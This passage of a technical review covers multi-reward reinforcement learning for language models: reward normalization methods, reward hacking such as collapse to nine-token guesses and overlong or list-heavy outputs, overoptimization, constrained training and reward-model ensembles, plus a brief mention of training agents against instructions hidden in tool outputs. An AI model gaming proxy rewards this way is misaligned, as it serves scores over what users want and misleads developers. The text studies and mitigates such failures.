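| Method | Weight of one raw point | Weight of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No division | wₖ | wₖσₖ |
| GRPO | wₖ / σₛ | wₖσₖ / σₛ |
| GDPO | wₖ / σₖ | wₖ |
| CorrGRPO | wₖ / √(sum of correlations) | wₖσₖ / √(sum of correlations) |

CorrGRPO restores small weights on hard prompts. When only shortness varies, the sum of correlations is 1, so a weight of 0.1 gives advantages of +0.05 and −0.05, where GRPO gives +1 and −1. When the rewards that vary are uncorrelated, the denominator is the square root of how many there are. CorrGRPO then nearly leaves out the standard deviation, the change that destroyed formatting in Liu and colleagues' test. But when Hu and colleagues trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on tool-calling data from the same source, all three produced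 fully correct calls more often with CorrGRPO than with GRPO. The formatting failure may therefore depend on the small model or training settings that Liu and colleagues used.

For code generation, Hu and colleagues compared all three methods with seven rewards. The figures are the percentages of problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over four benchmarks:

| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
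|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.0 | 26.0 | 28.1 |
| 1.5B | 35.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| 3B | 43.3 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
| 7B | 47.3 | 48.9 | 51.5 |

GDPO stayed within 0.2 points of GRPO on the three smaller models and led by 1.6 on the largest. CorrGRPO led throughout, though on the test set closest to the training data, its lead over GDPO was only one problem out of 228 at 0.5 billion parameters, compared with 18 at 7 billion. Adding CorrGRPO's denominator to GDPO's batch step lowered the average from 48.9 to 48.2. There was no reason to expect a gain, because the change multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same number.

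Differences in scale probably don't explain all of CorrGRPO's gains. Hu and colleagues also trained agents to complete tasks while resisting malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs, using two rewards, each either 0 or 1. On a combined measure of usefulness and security, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 89.6% with CorrGRPO and 60.1% with GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter model gained only 1.5 points over GRPO, and the 8-billion-parameter model lost 0.6. Because the two rewards had the same scale, the 3-billion-parameter model's gain more likely came from how much each prompt contributed to the batch.

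### When normalizing each reward hurts

Normalizing each reward gives the most weight to the proxies that vary least, and the model may have the least left to learn from those. Suppose the model writes 16 responses. Half are right, and all are correctly formatted except one of the right ones.

| Response | Number | GRPO | Each reward normalized first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, well formatted | 7 | +1.13 | +1.26 |
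| Right, badly formatted | 1 | −0.88 | −2.87 |
| Wrong, well formatted | 8 | −0.88 | −0.74 |

GRPO penalizes a right answer with a formatting slip and a correctly formatted wrong answer equally, as equal written weights imply. After separate normalization, the penalty for the formatting slip is almost four times the penalty for the wrong answer. This penalty grows as the model gets better at formatting. That may help eliminate the last few errors, but a response that the format checker wrongly marks as badly formatted receives the same heavy penalty.

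*RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a lower bound on this kind of noise for a single reward. When the reward has some random error, dividing by its standard deviation makes the minimum error in a prompt's estimated update proportional to 1 / (number of responses × variance of the reward), so cutting the variance to a quarter quadruples the minimum. GRPO has this problem when the total reward varies little. GDPO has it for each individual reward that varies little, even when the total varies a lot.

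Implementations usually add a small constant ε to the denominator. According to *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, ε stabilizes a reward that is nearly constant within a group. It can do so only if the reward's spread is comparable to ε. Hu and colleagues' code uses an ε of 0.000001, while the format reward in the example has a standard deviation of 0.24. Even a reward model whose scores range from 0.800 to 0.801 would have a spread far larger than ε, and normalization would enlarge those differences to the same scale as any other reward's.

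*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account, describes training a 4-billion-parameter search agent on rewards for answer quality, use of evidence, cost, redundancy and number of actions. Four versions that normalized each reward separately failed, while a single combined reward that made credit for behavior depend on correctness worked. Verma attributes the failures to correlation between the rewards, since an agent that searches well also costs more and the separate signals partly cancel. But normalizing doesn't change correlations, so the combined reward had the same conflict. Dilution, which Verma also mentions, seems a better explanation, because cost, redundancy and number of actions can together discourage searching, and normalizing enlarges whichever of them vary little. The evidence is weak, because the versions also differed in other ways, one was unstable and another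 ran out of memory.

### Why an easy reward can win at a low weight

Even when rewards are perfectly normalized, training can favor the wrong behavior if one reward is much easier to earn than the others. Liu and colleagues trained three models on 40,000 competition mathematics problems for 500 steps, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Training with either GRPO or GDPO maxed out the length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. GDPO then recovered more of the lost correctness than GRPO did. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, correctness under GRPO began to fall again after about 400 steps.

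On AIME 2024, a hard competition test, GDPO beat GRPO by 2.3 to 6.3 points on the three models but still left all of them less accurate than before training. For example, DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy fell from 55.4% to 53.1%, while the share of its answers over the limit fell from 85.6% to 0.2%.

Liu and colleagues then lowered the weight on length for this model and kept the weight on correctness at 1. Each cell gives AIME accuracy, followed by the share of over-length answers.

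| Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% | 54.4%, 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 53.8%, 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 54.7%, 3.9% |

Halving the weight barely loosened the length limit, and at a quarter of the original weight, fewer than 5% of answers exceeded it. Accuracy changed somewhat more, at least under GRPO, where it rose 3.1 points over the sweep. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so differences of a point or two mean little.

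A model that Li and colleagues analyze helps to explain why the weight has so little effect. It offers two ways of answering. A shortcut is always short and is right with probability η (eta). A careful answer is both right and short with the same probability η. Otherwise it is long, and right with probability ρ. If correctness has a weight of 1 and shortness a weight of w, the expected totals are

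shortcut: η + w

careful answer: η + (1 − η)ρ + wη.

The shortcut outscores the careful answer by (1 − η)(w − ρ), so it leads whenever w exceeds ρ. With equal weights, it leads unless careful work never fails. Halving w puts the careful answer ahead only on problems where ρ is above one half. If careful work succeeds 10% of the time, the weight has to be below 0.1. GRPO makes this worse because a small weight cancels entirely in groups without a right answer. Li and colleagues prove that with equal weights, idealized GRPO training ends at the shortcut from any starting point, even if the model is initially more likely to give careful answers.

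Their experiments used a stricter limit of 200 tokens on Qwen3 models that initially wrote almost 500 tokens and solved few of the problems. The table gives the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts, then the average length in tokens.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.0%, 479 | 7.6%, 497 |
| Correctness only | 48.1%, 328 | 63.4%, 310 |
| Correctness plus brevity, GRPO | 13.8%, 9 | 22.0%, 9 |
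| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1, GRPO | 20.2%, 40 | 21.3%, 9 |
| Correctness plus brevity, MO-GRPO | 15.1%, 9 | 21.7%, 9 |
| Credit only if both correct and brief | 14.2%, 9 | 21.9%, 9 |
| Correctness, plus brevity if correct | 45.3%, 220 | 58.1%, 175 |

A nine-token response is only a guess in an answer box. Normalizing each reward didn't prevent the collapse because it equalizes the spread of the rewards but not how hard they are to earn. Liu and colleagues saw no collapse this severe, probably because their length limit left room for real solutions and their models were already good at mathematics.

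Li and colleagues also tried a deliberately flawed reward for negative final answers. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, training with any weight from 0.1 to 0.5 ended with almost all answers negative, and lower weights only delayed this. On the 4-billion-parameter model, a weight of 0.1 was low enough to prevent this, so a developer could not have relied on a weight tuned on one model to work on the other.

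### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

A more reliable remedy is to make the easy reward conditional on the hard one. With a conditioned length reward, the total becomes

correct + w × (correct × short),

so a wrong answer earns 0 at any length, a long right answer earns 1, and a short right answer earns 1 + w. In the model with shortcuts, the careful answer now leads by (1 − η)ρ, whatever the value of w. A prompt with only wrong responses no longer rewards brevity at all.

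The condition must leave the hard reward intact. When Li and colleagues rewarded only answers that were both correct and brief, both models ended up giving bare guesses. Long correct answers earned nothing under that rule, so a short guess that happened to be correct was the easiest way to earn a reward.

Liu and colleagues repeated the weight sweep for DeepSeek-R1-7B with the conditioned reward. The cells again show AIME accuracy and the share of over-length answers.

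| Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 55.5%, 38.3% | 56.0%, 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 56.5%, 43.8% | 57.7%, 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 56.8%, 51.2% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

At a weight of 1, conditioning raised GDPO's accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the starting model's 55.4%, but over-length answers also rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Conditioning also made the weight a usable control under GRPO, where each reduction allowed more long answers and raised accuracy. Under GDPO, nearly all of the change in length came between weights of 1.0 and 0.75, and accuracy didn't change consistently with the weight.

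GDPO controls length more strictly than GRPO partly because it gives the length reward a larger effective weight. If 8 of 16 responses are correct and 2 of those are short, the length reward, which is conditioned on correctness, has a standard deviation of 0.33, while the correctness reward has one of 0.50. Normalizing each reward separately therefore makes a point of the length reward worth 1.5 times a point of correctness. The larger weight can't explain GDPO's higher accuracy, however, because raising the length reward's weight under GRPO lowered accuracy.

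Conditioning has drawbacks even when it works. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it shortened answers by 33% and 44% compared with training on correctness alone, but the share of problems solved in four attempts fell by 2.8 and 5.3 points. It also means that training doesn't penalize a wrong answer for being long, even though users still have to wait for it. This would be unacceptable for some qualities, such as safety, because a safety reward given only for correct answers would treat a dangerous wrong answer no worse than a harmless one.

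Someone also has to decide which reward the others depend on. Li and colleagues propose training briefly on each reward alone and choosing the one that moves the model least from its starting point, measured by KL divergence per token. In every setting they tried, that reward was correctness. They caution that a small shift doesn't guarantee that a reward reflects what people want, and the method assumes that a single reward should come first.

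Making one reward conditional on a goal doesn't protect that goal from the other rewards. When Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to write code, they rewarded the share of tests passed, and rewarded brevity only if all tests passed. With these two rewards, the model trained with GDPO passed more tests than the one trained with GRPO on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 points. They then added an unconditional reward for code that runs without errors. Under GDPO, errors became rarer on every benchmark, but the share of tests passed also fell on every benchmark, by up to 3.3 points. GDPO's lead over GRPO in tests passed disappeared on three of the four.

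## When correlated proxies stop tracking the goal

Responses can get worse even when every proxy score in a bundle rises, because each proxy tracks its goal only over some range of behavior. Overoptimization means pushing a proxy past the point where a higher score still means a better result. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does badly on new examples of its task. An overoptimized model still scores well on new examples, but the score no longer measures what people want.

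### Overoptimizing a single reward model

Measuring overoptimization with human raters is expensive because it takes so many ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its scores to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy models on these labels. They then optimized against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses without any further training, and the one with the highest proxy score becomes the answer.

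With both methods the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score closely follows

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

Here α sets the initial benefit and β sets how quickly it erodes. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β with a gain of α²/4β, so halving β doubles the maximum gain and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs. Larger proxy models had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment with n up to 60,000.

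Random scoring errors alone would not produce such a peak. Suppose a proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting high scores then favors quality and noise equally, so each point of proxy gain adds half a point of quality on average, and further selection never lowers expected quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may reward length even when extra length makes an answer worse.

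Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping early, because the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. Lambert writes that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given distance. Training settings may explain the disagreement, since Gao and colleagues suspected their result was sensitive to them.

Later work has found the same rise and fall elsewhere. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), it also occurs in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as

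√(the smaller of log M and K).

Moving further from the starting model therefore stops helping once K reaches about log M. Multiplying the amount of data by ten raises this threshold by only about 2.3 units of KL divergence.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and plain log M explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. The square-root form fit significantly better for the larger proxies when the labels had no noise. These results all come from selecting or reweighting sampled responses, and a trained model might behave differently.

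### Turning points for two proxies

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) describe their work as the first study of overoptimization when several proxies are combined. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation, using two proxies as rewards. One, METEOR, measures how closely the wording matches the line in the original dialogue, with credit for synonyms. The other is 1 if a classifier assigns the two lines the same intent, such as informing or asking a question, and 0 otherwise. To estimate quality, they averaged six other automatic metrics, three for similarity to the original text and three for variety.

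"Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF" found that when a model was trained on either proxy alone, quality rose and then fell. The paper calls the proxy score at which quality starts to fall the proxy point. The best pair of scores was estimated by fitting a surface to the quality measurements from all these runs and taking its highest point. That pair differed from the two proxy points found separately.

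A hypothetical example shows how correlation can cause this. Let x and y be two proxy scores, and let quality be −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)², which is highest when both scores are 1. If training on x alone also raises y by half as much, quality peaks at x = 1.2, because overshooting on x brings y closer to 1. If training on x lowers y by half as much, quality peaks at x = 0.4. Either figure would be the wrong limit for x in a joint run, where the best value of x is 1.

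The evidence that this happens in language models is thin. Moskovitz and colleagues studied one small model and two rewards, and they deliberately chose quality metrics that both proxies would eventually harm. The surface they fitted is a degree-10 polynomial in two variables, with 66 coefficients, and its data come from ten runs that each trained on a single proxy. The joint point is therefore a prediction about a region no joint run had explored. They also didn't vary the correlation between the proxies, so the shift could have another cause, such as one proxy mattering more when the other is high.

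### Constrained training

Their remedy is to give each proxy a target and let its weight adjust during training. In one version, the model should stay as close as possible to its starting point while its average score vᵢ on each proxy reaches at least a threshold θᵢ. Each threshold gets a Lagrange multiplier μᵢ, a weight that changes with the shortfall:

objective = −KL divergence + μ₁(v₁ − θ₁) + μ₂(v₂ − θ₂).

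Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes responses, and the scoring procedure rates them on every proxy and on their departure from the starting model.
2. The algorithm computes advantages for each of these separately and adds them, with the current multipliers as weights.
3. The model takes an ordinary training step on the combined advantages.
4. Each multiplier changes by a small step size times θᵢ − vᵢ, but never drops below zero.

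A proxy below its threshold thus gains weight every round, and one above it loses weight. Because noisy scores made the multipliers unstable, Moskovitz and colleagues also squeezed them into a fixed range. They compared three kinds of constraint:

| Constraint on each proxy | Main objective | Weight of a proxy above its threshold | Scores reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least θ | Stay near the starting model | Falls toward zero | Both thresholds met, intent well exceeded |
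| At most θ | Raise both proxies | Falls, and can turn negative | Both below their thresholds |
| Exactly θ | Stay near the starting model | Falls, and can turn negative | Both close to their thresholds |

One weakness of the "at least" version, as Moskovitz and colleagues point out, is that a proxy whose weight has reached zero may keep rising as training improves the others. Suppose intent and METEOR each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.6. Intent has passed its threshold and has a weight of 0, while METEOR is still below its threshold and has a weight of 1. By the covariance rule, ignoring the pull toward the starting model, intent still rises by 0.6η per step. Its weight can't go below zero, so the constraint can't push it back down.

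An "exactly" constraint can hold intent in place by giving it a weight of −0.6, which cancels METEOR's contribution. But this also reduces METEOR's rise from η to 0.64η. At a correlation of 0.9, the weight would have to be −0.9, and METEOR would rise by only 0.19η. Bringing two proxies to separate targets therefore gets harder as their correlation increases.

In the experiments, the "at least" and "exactly" versions both produced better quality than fixed weights. "Exactly" did slightly better than "at least", perhaps because the intent score overshot its threshold under "at least". The "at most" version did worse, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to instability. In one run, its multipliers and scores swung widely. The underlying theory guarantees only that the averages over training converge, not that the final model does. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe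 LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) modifies the update to address this gap.

Setting the thresholds 10% lower gave faster early progress but a lower plateau, while setting them 10% higher let the proxies pass their useful range. Thresholds taken from the joint surface worked better than those taken from the two separate turning points, which is the most direct evidence that the joint turning point is real. When Moskovitz and colleagues trained for three times as long, quality also held up better under the "exactly" constraint than under fixed weights.

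Setting the thresholds requires some access to the true goal. Moskovitz and colleagues used a search that adjusts the thresholds during a single run of 256,000 steps, compared with about 1.4 million steps for ten preliminary runs and a final one. They caution that few pairs of thresholds were feasible in their task, so the search may have started close to a good one.

### Tests on larger models

Quality can change even when training holds a proxy score at its threshold. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested constrained training on Alpaca-7B, constraining one proxy at a time and measuring quality with a gold model built on Llama3-8B. The proxy score stayed near its threshold as intended, but the gold score kept changing. Many different sets of responses can have the same average proxy score, and the constraint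 does not determine which of them the model moves toward.

Dai and colleagues therefore examined individual responses, calling one unsupported if it contained a token that a language model estimated would not occur at that point in the reward model's training data. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 76% of comparisons between supported responses but only 58% between unsupported ones, and unsupported responses became more common as training went on. Their method treats unsupported tokens as if they led to the worst possible reward. With this method, the gold score kept rising for all three proxy sizes they tried. They leave bundles of proxies to future work.

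Li and colleagues tested correctness as the main reward, with a constraint that at least half of responses be under 200 tokens. Once enough responses were short, the multiplier on the brevity constraint fell to zero within about 20 steps, and training continued on correctness alone. Yet both Qwen3 models ended up with the same nine-token guesses as under a plain sum of the two rewards. By then, the models had probably almost stopped writing full solutions, so the correctness reward had little to reinforce.

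This result shows that removing a proxy's weight does not necessarily undo the changes it has already caused. It does not refute the method of Moskovitz and colleagues, whose main objective pulls the model back toward its starting point. Li and colleagues used no such pull and set no minimum for correctness.

### A definition based on correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines failure relative to the starting policy rather than as a fall from a peak. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the starting policy's behavior. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for that proxy gets a lower true reward than the starting policy did. One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed correlates with short commutes under normal driving, but cars trained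 to maximize average speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while everyone on the ramps was stuck.

If accuracy is the true goal, then by this standard Lu and Jiang's base model did not hack its rewards, because it finished well above its starting accuracy. The instruction-tuned model usually did, finishing with lower accuracy than it started with.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much improvement a correlation guarantees. If the correlation is r and both gains are in standard deviations under the starting policy, then

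true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures distance from the starting policy. It is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the new probability divided by the old one, minus 1. If r = 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5 at a χ² divergence of 1. At a divergence of 4, the lower bound is −0.25, which no longer guarantees an improvement. A response that has become a hundred times as likely counts as 99 in the χ² average but only 4.6 in the KL divergence, so a χ² penalty is much stronger than a KL penalty on responses that the starting model almost never wrote.

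Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The starting model scored 16.37 on the true reward. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, while a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and a χ² penalty to 16.94. The two penalties' scores differ by little compared with the variation between runs. The researchers also used the true reward to choose the best strength for each penalty, which a developer couldn't do. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

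### Applying the definition to a bundle

For a bundle, the proxy in this definition is the total score. If proxy i has standard deviation σᵢ and correlates at ρᵢ with the true goal, the total correlates with the goal at

r = (w₁σ₁ρ₁ + … + wₙσₙρₙ) / σₛ,

where σₛ is the standard deviation of the total. Two equally weighted proxies that each correlate at 0.6 with the goal give a total that correlates at 0.85 if they are uncorrelated with each other, but only at 0.63 if they correlate at 0.8. A near-duplicate adds little, and the same reasoning explains why an ensemble of reward models helps only as far as their errors differ.

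Because this r pools responses to all prompts, the within-prompt correlation is again the better guide to training. Even that may not last, and no proxy has to be faulty for it to fail. Li and colleagues calculate an example from their model of shortcuts and careful answers, with correctness and brevity equally weighted in training and a true goal that weights them 0.9 and 0.1:

| Way of answering | Share at the start | Average total score | Average true value |
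|---|---|---|---|
| Long and always wrong | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Short guess | 5% | 1.10 | 0.19 |
| Careful solution | 45% | 1.01 | 0.83 |

The total initially has a correlation of 0.93 with the true value across these ways of answering, mainly because the long wrong answers score zero on both. Training first eliminates those answers, and the true value rises. Once only guesses and careful solutions remain, the correlation is −1, because guesses have the higher total and the lower true value. The model gradually shifts to guessing, and the true value falls to 0.19, half its starting value of 0.38.

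Whether this counts as a failure depends on the true goal. Li and colleagues call it multi-reward hacking when the policy with the highest total serves the true goal less well than some policy with a lower total. If users cared as much about brevity as about correctness, the short guess in this example would be the better answer, and training would have found it.

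## Errors that reward models in an ensemble share

Developers who distrust a single reward model can train several for the same purpose and combine their scores. Because the models are all proxies for the same goal, their scores should correlate, but their errors may also correlate. Averaging cancels part of the errors when one model overrates long answers and another overrates short ones, but if both overrate long answers, the average does too. An error that all the reward models make on the same response is called a common-mode error, and adding more models of the same kind does not remove it.

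### Three ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three rules. The first takes the mean of the scores. The second takes the worst case, meaning the lowest score. The third lowers the mean when the models disagree:

combined score = mean − λ × variance of the models' scores.

Suppose three reward models score three replies, and λ is 0.5. The first reply is good. The second is off topic, but one model badly overrates it. The third is long and empty, and all three models overrate it.

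| Reply | True quality | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Off topic | 0 | 4.0, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.40 | 0.1 | −0.29 |
| Long and empty | 0 | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

The mean ranks the off-topic reply above the good one because one large error outweighs two nearly accurate scores. The other two rules rank the off-topic reply last. All three rank the long, empty reply first.

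The worst-case rule also requires scores with a common zero point. Training on comparisons doesn't set one, so one model could score everything 5 points lower than the others, and the lowest score would then always come from that model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

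### Early experiments with ensembles

Coste and colleagues used the method of Gao and colleagues, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human raters. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and most of their ensembles had five 44-million-parameter models that differed only in random seed. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among raters.

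With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than the average single model's, and up to about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. The worst-case and penalized rules showed no overoptimization even at 12,500 samples per prompt, but the mean rule did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the worst-case and penalized rules needed a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 to prevent overoptimization, while a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which also lowered the gold score. Most of the benefit came from the first four ensemble members.

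These conditions favored ensembles because the wrong labels were random, so the data contained no systematic human bias for every member to learn. Eisenstein and colleagues, who trained on real human comparisons for two of their three tasks, were less optimistic. They pretrained five versions of T5, an older language model, at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed that determined the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each version five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

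The table shows how often the best of 64 summaries, or the best of 32 dialogue replies, beat a response from the starting model. A larger T5 reward model judged each comparison. The reward models being tested had 3 billion parameters each, and the ensembles used the mean score of five.

| Reward | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
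| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

How the ensemble combined its reward models' scores mattered less than which models were in it. With five pretraining seeds, the other combination rules scored between 88.3% and 89.5% on summaries. One 3-billion-parameter model did about as well as an ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining, which scored 85.0%.

Ensembles with different pretraining seeds helped more than ensembles whose members shared a seed, because reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network share more errors. When one reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, the average score of the chosen summaries rose by 2.21 points under that model, 1.96 under models with the same pretraining, and 1.68 under models with different pretraining. All 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, so these differences would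 not have shown up before optimization.

Some faults survived even with different pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues found five in models trained against an ensemble of this kind:

- About half of the dialogue replies contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the training data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The longest passage copied from the post also doubled.
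- News summaries trained for factual consistency became very short.
- The same news summaries left out numbers.

Every member of the ensemble gave higher scores for these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models' scores differ in useful ways on responses near the boundary between good and bad, but that the models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction on responses far from their training data. Optimization moves the model being trained toward those distant responses.

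### The effective number of judges

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze how much error remains after averaging the scores of several judges. They use "judge" for any reward model or language model that scores responses. A judge's score is the response's true quality, plus an offset that is the same for every response to the prompt, plus an error that varies by response. The offset can't change which response scores highest, so only the error can distort selection.

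In the simplest case, judge j's error has two independent parts:

eⱼ = c + uⱼ.

The common-mode part c is the same for every judge, and the individual part uⱼ is independent across judges. If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two errors correlate at ρ, then c has variance ρσ² and uⱼ has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging J judges leaves c untouched and divides the variance of the individual part by J:

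variance of the mean error = σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/J] = σ² [1 + (J − 1)ρ] / J.

With independent judges, the variance would be σ² divided by their number. The effective number of judges is therefore the number of independent judges that would give the same variance:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

| Error correlation ρ | 5 judges | 20 judges | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | none |
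| 0.2 | 2.78 | 4.17 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.25 |

If five judges' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, adding fifteen more judges with the same correlation raises the effective number of independent judges by less than 0.25. Keeping the five judges and lowering the correlation to 0.2 raises it by more than 1.

### What selection does with the remaining error

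Choosing the highest-scoring of K responses favors those with positive errors. Let v be the variance of the ensemble's mean error. If large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, Afrin and Shihab prove that the chosen response's score exceeds its true quality, on average and apart from the offset, by at most

√(2v log K),

where log is the natural logarithm. The proof first shows that the largest of K errors averages at most (log K)/t + tv/2 for any positive t. Setting t to √(2 log K / v) makes this as small as possible and gives the formula.

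The table applies the bound to judges with an error variance of 1 and K = 16. The last two columns show actual averages, not bounds, assuming that quality and errors are normally distributed, quality is independent of the errors, and quality also has a variance of 1.

| Judges | ρ | v | Bound on overstatement | Actual overstatement | Quality of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.0 | 2.35 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
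| 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.82 | 0.84 | 1.40 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.72 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.05 | 0.32 | 1.61 |

A perfect judge would reach a quality of 1.77. Five judges with independent errors come much closer to that than any number of judges whose errors correlate at 0.5. The bound on overstatement is loose because the winning response usually isn't the one with the largest error. In simulations with 120 combinations of settings, the overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound.

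As with a single reward model, random errors make selection less effective but don't lower quality. Quality falls only when the models share errors on unusual responses, such as the lists and overlong summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

An obvious safeguard is to distrust scores on which the judges disagree, as the penalized rule does. But disagreement measures only the individual errors. It is the variance of the judges' scores around their mean, and subtracting that mean removes everything the judges have in common. If the judges' offsets are equal, the expected disagreement is

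σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

If five judges have independent errors with unit variance, their disagreement is 0.80 and the variance of their mean score is 0.20. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, disagreement falls to 0.08 but the variance of the mean rises to 0.92, so the judges agree more while their mean becomes less reliable.

A shared error can't be corrected from the scores alone. Scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 for the long, empty reply could come from accurate judges if the reply is worth 2, or from judges with a shared error of 2 if it is worth 0. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that raising a response's true quality by any amount and lowering every judge's error by the same amount leaves all the scores unchanged. Telling the two cases apart requires outside information or an assumption about the errors.

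The usual outside information is a stronger reference judge, but its noise looks like common-mode error. A researcher estimates each judge's error by subtracting the reference's score from the judge's. If the reference has an independent error η with variance τ², every estimated error contains −η, which adds τ² to every variance and covariance but leaves disagreement unchanged. When σ² = τ² = 1, five judges with independent errors appear to have a correlation of 0.5 and an effective number of 1.67.

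A reference evaluator can also hide errors it shares with the reward models. If it overrates long answers as much as they do, subtracting its scores from theirs cancels the error. This may have happened in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, where a T5 evaluator trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models showed less reward hacking than a PaLM 2 evaluator that had not been trained on them.

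Afrin and Shihab propose using two references to estimate the covariance of two judges' errors. They subtract one reference from the first judge's score and the other reference from the second judge's score. The covariance of these differences equals the true covariance of the judges' errors if the references' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. In a simulation where the mean error had a true variance of 0.625, a single reference with unit noise gave an estimate of 1.63, while two references gave 0.62. The independence condition is hard to meet, because two language models from different companies may still make the same mistakes.

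### Audits of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab audited five reward models, three built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral, using a single Llama-based reward model as the reference. Two small language models each wrote 32 responses to 200 test prompts. A panel of four reward models from all three families had an effective number of independent models of about 1.5. Compared with one of the DeBERTa models alone, the panel reduced how much the chosen response's quality was overstated, from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The quality gap between the chosen response and the best available one shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45, respectively. Afrin and Shihab argue that noise in the reference makes the effective number look too low, but the size of this effect is unknown.

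Reference reward models can disagree so much that the result depends on which one is used. In another test, two held-out reward models from different families had a correlation of 0.42 on grade-school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The estimated shortfall on the open-ended prompts was 4.0 with one model as the reference and 7.3 with the other.

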